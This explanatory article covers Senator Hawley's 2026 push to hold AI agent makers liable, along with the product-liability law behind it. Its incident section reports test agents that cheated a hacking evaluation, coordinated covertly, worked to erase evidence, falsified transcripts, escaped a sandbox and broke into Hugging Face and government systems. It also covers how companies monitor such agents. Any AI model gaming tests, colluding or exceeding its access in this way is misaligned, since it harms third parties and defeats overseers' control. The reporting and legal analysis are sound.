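# Senator Hawley's September 2026 argument that makers of AI agents should be liable as product makers

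## The AI agent incidents and the hearing they led to

On 30 September 2026 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a Senate subcommittee that AI agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should be held responsible for the damage. The next day he and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which targets the companies that build agents and the people who run them when those agents hack into computer systems. Hawley's argument used the language of product liability, the law that makes sellers of defective products pay for the injuries those products cause. The bill would instead amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute. Both the argument and the bill responded to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that summer, in which models under test broke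 into other people's computers.

### Agents, developers and fault

An AI agent is an AI model combined with software that lets it pursue a goal by taking actions on computer systems, often without a person approving each step. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for someone to read, an agent can run programs, log in to services and work for hours. Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), told the subcommittee that agents can now finish tasks that would take human experts days, as Krishnan reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026). Agents work so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and companies use other AI systems to monitor them.

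The developer is the company that designs and trains an agent or the model behind it. The operator is the person or business that runs the agent, called the "deployer" or "user" in some laws and bills. If a hospital licenses an agent to manage its appointments, the hospital is the operator and the AI company is the developer. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley's plan would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

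Much then depends on what "reckless" means. Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take. Recklessness is going ahead despite a known or obvious serious risk when avoiding it would be a small burden compared with the risk. Strict liability is responsibility for harm without proof of carelessness or intent. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and shuts down a pharmacy's computers. To prove negligence, the pharmacy would have to show that a careful developer would have built a better barrier. To prove recklessness, it would have to show that the developer ran the test even though it knew the barrier was failing or could hardly have missed it. Under strict liability, neither the developer's state of mind nor its precautions would matter.

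Civil and criminal cases also differ in who brings them. In a civil case, one party sues another, usually for money and sometimes for a court order, and generally has to show that its account is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the government brings the charge, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can seek fines or prison. Most serious crimes also require proof of a guilty state of mind, which is hard to apply when software did the hacking.

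### The Hugging Face incident

The hearing focused mainly on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR report, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

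METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, to do the analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information. There was so much text that the investigators had AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", do much of the reading. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained entries that the agents themselves had falsified, all on a small scale. The broad outline is therefore well supported, but the exact counts are estimates.

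OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. The tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's shorter public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

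OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but some of them found a way to leave messages on an internal software service, and others found the messages. Within hours, the agents had posted a method for working out the flags without solving the tasks. They assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so hundreds of them worked on ways to make a fake solution pass as a real one or to erase the evidence of cheating.

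According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort and was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI put more weight on the agents' search for solutions online. On either account, the intrusion resulted from the agents' cheating on a test, and no person had ordered it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the intrusion did not raise the agents' scores.

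The agents reached the public internet on 8 July. By 10 July they had collected Hugging Face login credentials exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. OpenAI found that they ran their own code on 41 of the platform's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Agents also attacked OpenAI's internal network, where they were able to read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

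Some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One agent noted that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. Other agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's commercial model, and was trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used it. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Its agents repeated one of the break-in methods and copied some private test data into a public dataset, running without the protections that versions for paying customers have. The incident is an odd starting point for Hawley's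 argument about product makers, because OpenAI was both developer and operator, and the model behind most of the intrusion was not for sale.

Press accounts differ on how many agents took part. Krishnan wrote of hundreds, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, gave approximately 1,000. METR's investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, so "hundreds" is right for the attackers, but 1,000 matches neither group. The total number of agents in the tests is less clear. METR's report put it in the tens of thousands, while Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that Painter put it at about 10,000 in his testimony.

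### What OpenAI knew, and when

The weeks before the attack matter as much as the attack itself in judging whether OpenAI was careless or worse. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in May, and on 26 May some of them gained internet access they should not have had. An internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

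On 4 July the agents' activity made the service crash. Investigators found the next day that an unidentified person or program had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the credentials the agents had been sharing and blocked the known weak points. It resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

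Detection was slow after that too. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff traced the activity to their own agents only after a fresh alert on 19 July, and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI has conceded much of this. It wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also disclosed that it had not been running its system for monitoring agents' reasoning on these tests, and that the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In its defence, the company says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the message board was or why it mattered. OpenAI is the only source for that last claim.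 METR's work did not cover the events of May or the company's handling of its own investigation.

In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September, Hawley called the company "reckless" for continuing to test after it had detected rogue behaviour, and complained that it had redacted important details, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. His proposal three weeks later used the same word as its legal standard.

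### Other disclosures

Within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered third-party systems without authorization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to pass messages to one another.

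In late September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that OpenAI's agents had also entered Australian government websites. In June they had broken into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but had not reached individuals' medical records. OpenAI took almost three months to tell the government. It apologized on 29 September and admitted handling the matter badly, Smalley and Greig reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). Three days later the company disclosed a break-in at another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). At the hearing, Hawley went through a string of recent cyberattacks on American agencies, LaCasse reported.

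In all the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have described in detail, the agents were, at least in theory, under the control of the company that built them. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos told senators about a different problem. In an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, a human attacker used an AI system to find the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly try thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default logins. A law written for cases like the Hugging Face incident would fall mainly on the developer, but in Monterrey the operator was a criminal and the developer may have known nothing about the attack.

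Nobody outside the companies can tell how many more incidents there are. Liu reported that Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised concerns that many may never become public. Almost everything known about the intrusions comes from the companies responsible for them or from their victims.

### The White House accord

The day before the hearing, OpenAI issued its apology to Australia. The same day, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company in a California court over the Hugging Face incident, under the state's computer-access law. The group asked for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but not for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

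Meanwhile, at the White House, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump had that day ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The signatories included the chief executives Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. Elon Musk signed as the founder of xAI, and OpenAI's signatory was its president, Greg Brockman, rather than Altman, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

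The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor who assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

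The first layer is directly relevant to the summer's events. It includes making sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* quotes it. If OpenAI had monitored its July tests this way, it might well have caught the agents in time.

But the accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, and it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. Trump described it as "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, said at the hearing that a company could choose to stop being morally bound. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The accord also gives a company in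 Hugging Face's position no right to compensation.

### The hearing

The Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census held the hearing, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", on the afternoon of 30 September in the Dirksen Senate Office Building. The subcommittee is part of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, whose page *Rogue AI* (2026) records the details. The subcommittee's responsibilities include overseeing disaster management, and Hawley had used his position as its chairman to open an inquiry into OpenAI earlier that month.

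Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) lists the five witnesses who testified. Painter appeared for METR, which had helped investigate the incident. Marius Hobbhahn is chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was the only legal scholar and gave most of the testimony on liability. Gaudette, a senior vice president at Dragos, spoke about attacks on utilities and other industrial systems. Daniel Kokotajlo is executive director of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He worked at OpenAI until 2024, when he resigned partly in protest.

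Kim was the ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party. Republicans Rick Scott and Ashley Moody of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa took part, as did Democrats Blumenthal, Gary Peters of Michigan and Ruben Gallego of Arizona. Scott and Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China, a position closer to Trump's than to their chairman's. Peters shared some of their concern about China, but the Democrats generally wanted mandatory safety standards.

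No AI developer was on the panel. Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had reached the company only on Friday, five days before the hearing. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks and looked forward to working with Hawley on federal safety legislation. Hawley's September letter to OpenAI had asked 16 detailed questions about the incident, with answers due on 1 October, the day after the hearing.

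## What Hawley said about AI agents and their makers

Hawley argued in a Washington Post op-ed on 29 September, and again at the hearing the next afternoon, that companies that make AI agents should pay if they were reckless, and that reckless users should too. Three weeks earlier, in a letter to Altman, he had asked what would happen to banks and utilities if AI agents hacked into their systems, and who would be liable, according to The Blaze's *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (2026). Reporters quoted his remarks at the hearing in fragments, without giving their order, but the steps of his argument are easy to follow.

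### The comparison with other products

"At the end of the day, they're a product," Hawley said of AI agents. In the press accounts, he does not defend that classification, which is legally contested. Presumably he meant that even when an agent acts on its own, a company built and deployed it.

Hawley then cited the rule that people who make a faulty product have to pay when it causes harm. "Every corporation in this country that makes a product abides by it," he said, in Krishnan's account. He presented the July escape from OpenAI's sandbox as the sort of failure that would lead to recalls or lawsuits in another industry.

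Hawley's argument implies that AI companies are now exempt from a rule that binds everyone else, which is not obviously true. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several lawsuits against AI providers, argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can provide much of the accountability needed, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

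Hawley had already made this comparison when he and Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, introduced the AI LEAD Act exactly a year before the hearing. The act would classify AI systems as products. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, gives his example of a defective toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. In that example, the product harms the family it was made for. In 2026 he spoke of agents that "crash a hospital ER" or "shut down a bank so that folks can't get their money". Such a hospital or bank might never have dealt with the developer, much as Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests.

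Hawley said that if a company makes an agent "in a reckless kind of way" and the agent causes "significant harm and damage", "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". He did not say how large a loss would count as significant.

The hospital and bank examples were hypothetical. In the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic had described, agents got into systems and sometimes took data or credentials, but they did not close an emergency room or cut anyone off from their savings. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned that month that agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months and cause billions of dollars in damage, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Forecasts like this help Hawley because a developer whose chief executive has publicly predicted such damage would struggle to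 argue that nobody saw the danger, which would make recklessness easier to prove.

The last step in Hawley's argument was a prediction about the companies' behaviour. If developers knew they would be liable for "the bad stuff their agents did", he said, "maybe they pay a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train the agents. The understatement sounds deliberate. Reporters quoted no evidence for the prediction. He was bolder when he and Murphy announced their bill, saying that AI companies would have "every incentive to keep their products safe", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

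### Users and criminal charges

In his op-ed, as quoted by MeriTalk, Hawley wrote that his legislation would make corporations liable for their agents' actions "when they design the agents in a reckless fashion", and users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

The comparison with manufacturers does not support holding users liable. A driver who causes a crash is liable because of the driving, no matter who built the car. Hawley based user liability on a broader principle, which he called fundamental to American law: "You are responsible for the damage you cause." That principle covers both makers and users, but it is harder to apply to an agent than to a car. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so someone could argue that the agents, not the company, caused the damage. On Hawley's account, a person is responsible for what an agent did because that person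 was reckless, taking an unjustifiable risk in building it or letting it loose.

He also wanted criminal penalties. He argued that federal laws against hacking should apply to AI companies, and that prosecutors should be able to charge a company that knows its agents are capable of criminal conduct and fails to create reasonable safeguards. Users would face charges if they knowingly deployed an agent and allowed it to commit crimes such as crashing systems or stealing data.

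Read literally, the criminal test for companies could expose a company to prosecution for a lapse too small to make it pay damages. This is odd because the law usually demands more for a conviction than for a damages award. A developer that tests how well its models can hack, as OpenAI did in July, will nearly always know that its agents are capable of a crime. The case would then depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, which is a test of negligence. The oddity may come from MeriTalk's summary, since the wording of the criminal test is its paraphrase and not a quotation from Hawley.

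### What he was arguing against

Much of what Hawley said at the hearing was a reply to the heads of the AI companies. He said executives announce that "our product is out of control" and immediately add, "But we're not responsible for it". Then, he said, they ask for an antitrust exemption and for regulation, "except that they want to write all the regulations". According to LaCasse, Hawley answered "No, no, no" and rejected the exemption, rules written by the companies and any more collusion between them.

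AI companies did request an antitrust exemption. In mid-September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to put an AI exemption into a defense bill. A week after the hearing, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had made a much larger request, asking both Congress and federal regulators for a broad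 exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

But Hawley did not distinguish between the companies. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that he saw no need for a waiver to let them discuss it. Some antitrust experts also thought the waiver unnecessary. They pointed out that existing doctrines allow competitors to coordinate on preventing catastrophic risks, and that the antitrust authorities had already said companies may share information about cybersecurity. If they are right, refusing the waiver would block little useful safety work, although an agreement to slow down goes well beyond sharing information.

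The line about disclaiming responsibility was Hawley's own parody, not a quotation from any executive. Several executives had signed an accord the day before declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Roll Call. That statement commits companies to being careful but not to paying anyone if they fail, and Hawley was talking about payment.

Hawley objected to the antitrust exemption mainly because of the companies' power. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 15 September, he said "Absolutely not" to letting three or four of "the most powerful companies in the history of the world" collude, according to the Politico report in Mark's *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (2026). Others in his party shared his objection. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the executives'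 position "lunacy" at the same hearing. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in a personal capacity that a request for both regulation and an antitrust exemption alarmed him, because new rules could shut out competitors. Hawley differed from most Republicans on liability, where he wanted new legal duties that Trump had resisted.

Hawley's dislike of rules written by the industry predates his 2026 argument. In 2023 he said that an individual right to sue was generally more effective than giving power to agencies "who then get immediately captured by the industry" (*Josh Hawley’s solution to concerns about artificial intelligence?*, The Kansas City Star, 2023). Someone who holds that view could easily treat lawsuits as a replacement for regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026), the AI critic Marcus complained that a growing number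 of people on the technolibertarian right were doing this. Marcus supports liability and endorsed a post of Hawley's in favour of it, but argues that liability is pointless without the right regulation.

Hawley does not fit the pattern Marcus described. He also wrote a bill, which Blumenthal co-sponsored, that would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced AI and assess risks such as loss of control. He objected to the companies writing the rules, and was willing to have at least one federal agency help oversee them.

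Hawley told the hearing that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity with extinction, the biggest of the executives' warnings. Trump had called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Hawley had given the warnings more prominence in his letter to Altman. It cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the hearing, he wanted to discuss holding "the product makers accountable" instead of "talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". His argument did not depend on the extinction claim, because a crashed emergency room is reason enough to ask who pays.

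### "Faulty" and "reckless"

Hawley was less consistent about when a maker should pay. At the hearing, he treated a faulty product as enough in one remark but required the maker to have been reckless in another. His statements before and after the hearing vary in the same way.

| Date | Occasion | Hawley's words | What would make the maker pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Introduction of the AI LEAD Act | "a defective toy car" | A defect that injures someone | Senator Josh Hawley's office |
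| 17 September 2026 | Social media post | "whatever bad stuff their bots do" | Any harm an agent does | Marcus |
| 29 September 2026 | Washington Post op-ed | "in a reckless fashion" | Reckless design | MeriTalk |
| 30 September 2026 | Hearing | "a faulty product" | A fault that causes harm | Krishnan |
| 30 September 2026 | Hearing | "in a reckless kind of way" | Reckless making and significant harm | Roll Call |
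| October 2026 | Statement on the new bill | "any damage that is caused" | Any damage, if agents "wreak havoc" | MeriTalk |

Suppose a developer tests an agent thoroughly and fixes every problem it finds, but misses one obscure flaw that later leads the agent to shut down a bank. Under Hawley's first remark, the developer would be liable because the agent was faulty, but under his second it would not be, because it was not reckless.

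Hawley most likely meant "faulty" as a loose statement of a general principle and "reckless" as his actual proposal. The op-ed supports this reading because it was the more considered text and was about the planned legislation. In it, Hawley applied recklessness to makers and users alike. But the principle goes further than the proposal. If other manufacturers must pay for faulty products whether or not they were reckless, equal treatment would make AI developers pay on the same terms. By adding recklessness, Hawley would give them an easier rule than the one he said binds every other corporation. He did not explain why in the remarks that reporters quoted.

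He also used "reckless" for different kinds of conduct. In the letter to Altman he applied it to how OpenAI had run a test, and in the op-ed to how a company designs an agent. The difference hardly matters for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents. It would matter a good deal if a hospital bought a soundly designed agent and kept it running after it began to misbehave, because the hospital would then be the reckless party.

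Krishnan wrote that Hawley was pushing for "strict developer liability". That is fair if "strict" means tough, but the legal term does not fit a proposal that depends on proof of recklessness. Hawley's "faulty product" remark comes closer to the legal meaning, as does his social media post, which taken literally would make companies pay for any harm at all. But neither described the legislation he was planning, and in the accounts of the hearing he does not ask for strict liability by name. Ohm, the law professor on the panel, did ask for it. Ohm's proposal, as LaCasse described it, was limited to serious physical injuries and deaths, so it could have covered patients hurt in the hospital crash but not customers locked out of their bank accounts.

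## Whether an AI agent counts as a product in law

Hawley called AI agents products without arguing the point, but the label affects what an injured person has to prove. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American injury law that many state courts have adopted, makes the seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product liable even if the seller took all possible care. If an agent is a service or a source of information instead, the person it harms generally has to prove negligence. Some people would call the product rules "highly punitive", according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), and that view helps explain why AI companies resist the label.

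### The definition and the kinds of defect

The newer Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity and real estate, count when they are distributed and used in a similar enough way to tangible personal property. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida quoted this definition in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Section 402A, which Florida follows, gives only examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair.

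An AI agent is not tangible, so a claimant has to argue that it resembles tangible things. The claimant also has to show that someone distributed it commercially. Commercial distribution is easy to show for an agent that OpenAI sells to businesses, but not for the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

Even if an agent is a product, the claimant must show that it was defective. The law recognizes three kinds of defect:

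- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked brake line in one car out of thousands.
- A design defect is a fault in the plan itself, so that every car has unsafe brakes.
- A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

Most claims about agents would probably concern design, because copies of a model are normally identical. Under the Third Restatement, the claimant must show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Some courts instead ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

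The alternative-design test is harder to apply to an agent than to a car. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, and that training had reinforced some of their more elaborate cheating. A claimant could propose, as the alternative design, a model trained to stop and report that it was stuck. But developers shape a model's behaviour through training and cannot simply specify it, so an expert would have to show that the alternative training would have worked without making the agent useless for ordinary tasks.

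### Software as a product or a service

According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), courts have typically treated software as a service, and it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. Courts have also generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, though the physical disc or book that contains them may be one. Judges rejected product liability claims over a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing and over the text of *Dungeons & Dragons*.

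Courts have disagreed about whether apps and social media are products. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state allowed product claims over particular features of social media platforms. A Florida trial court had gone further in 2022, holding that Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff, who had been hit by a Lyft driver, argued that the app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app and not from any idea it expressed.

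That reasoning applies better to an agent than to a chatbot. When an agent uses stolen credentials to enter a server, the harm comes from a computer carrying out the agent's commands, not from anyone reading and believing its words. This is true even though the commands are also text, as a developer could point out.

It also matters little that a hospital or bank might never have bought anything from the developer. Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, and noted that every other state to face the question had done the same. Hawley therefore has some legal support for extending his argument from a child with a toy car to a hospital with no connection to the AI company.

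The stronger objection is that AI companies sell access rather than a product. Customers usually pay to use a model on the developer's computers, and the developer can change it at any time without delivering anything to them. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its California filings, according to the National Law Review, which notes that the product claims would fail if the court agreed.

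### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbots that play fictional characters. He became attached to chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*, grew withdrawn and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices.

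The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the case proceed, including the product claims, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Conway separated the design of the app from what the chatbots said. Garcia had complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, which are content. But she had also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its defects "rather than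 ideas or expressions within the app".

This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, since the alleged defects did their harm through conversations. The companies had also argued that the chatbots' words were speech protected by the First Amendment. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that they were speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticizes her analysis of the issue as cursory. An agent that breaks into a computer would pose less of a speech problem.

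The ruling's treatment of component makers may matter more to developers of agents. Conway allowed Garcia to pursue Google as a component maker because she alleged that Google had built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. Many businesses build agents on another company's model. If other courts follow Conway, a model's developer could face a product claim over an agent that a different company assembled, provided the model was defective and caused the harm, or the developer took a substantial part in integrating it.

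Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and others from Colorado, New York and Texas, so her case was not tested at trial. The court dismissed it and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Conway's ruling is useful to later claimants, but it is one trial judge's decision on unproven allegations and does not bind other courts.

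In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The plaintiffs won even though the court had declined to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. A claimant can therefore still win when a court does not treat the technology as a product, but has to prove carelessness.

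That same month, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI over a person's use of ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit. Claimants, like companies, choose whichever legal label helps them, and this complaint treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services, as Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* explains.

A court in San Francisco has grouped lawsuits against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but whether ChatGPT is a product remains one of the main questions in those cases.

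### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida has made the most direct use of product law. Its attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) includes two strict liability claims, one over design and the other over warnings. In both, it describes ChatGPT as "a product subject to Florida's strict product liability laws".

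Florida makes three arguments that the design is defective. It says that an ordinary user would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. It says that the dangers outweigh the benefits, and it cites the executives' own warnings of human extinction among those dangers. It also says that OpenAI could have adopted a safer design.

Florida's last argument is weak. In its complaint, the state proposes a chatbot without the "harm-causing features" and says OpenAI should have listened to its scientists and kept its safety research teams. Better management might well have produced a safer chatbot, but Florida will need to identify the technical changes that would have prevented the injuries.

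OpenAI could also quote the complaint to argue that ChatGPT is a service. In describing how ChatGPT works, Florida's lawyers wrote that such chatbots provide "an online service", and they used the same term to bring OpenAI under a federal children's privacy law. Florida can reply, as Garcia did, that something may have features of both a product and a service.

OpenAI is already contesting the product label elsewhere in Florida. In October it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants amended their suits, and by 25 November OpenAI had again asked for dismissal (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A decision could show whether another federal judge in Florida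 accepts Conway's reasoning.

Most other states have avoided this dispute. On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The suits are therefore closer to one legal theory than to eight independent judgments that OpenAI broke the law.

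The eight states allege under consumer-protection law that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also allege a public nuisance. The states criticize the chatbot's design, but a consumer-protection claim does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a "product" in the Restatement's sense.

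Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman later that month under its deceptive trade practices act, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The state's announcement repeats Florida's list of harms almost word for word but does not mention strict product liability.

Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the eight states also cite AI cybersecurity incidents as evidence of poor risk management. But the suits are mainly about chatbots and their users. The consumer claims are a poor model for the cases Hawley described, because a company whose servers an agent has broken into was not misled by an advertisement for ChatGPT.

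### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley had proposed settling the question by statute a year earlier. The first finding in the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is that AI systems "are products". Durbin introduced the bill with Hawley after three parents testified at a hearing that chatbots had harmed their children, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The bill would be less necessary if courts already clearly treated AI systems as products.

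The bill treats any AI system as a "covered product". It defines an AI system as software or a similar tool that can use algorithmic methods to make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions towards a set objective. The word "actions" covers agents. The definition might also cover ordinary software, since the methods can be "static" and need not involve machine learning.

A claimant could hold a developer liable on any of four grounds:

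- The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
- The developer failed to take reasonable care in providing instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express warranty, meaning a specific promise about it.
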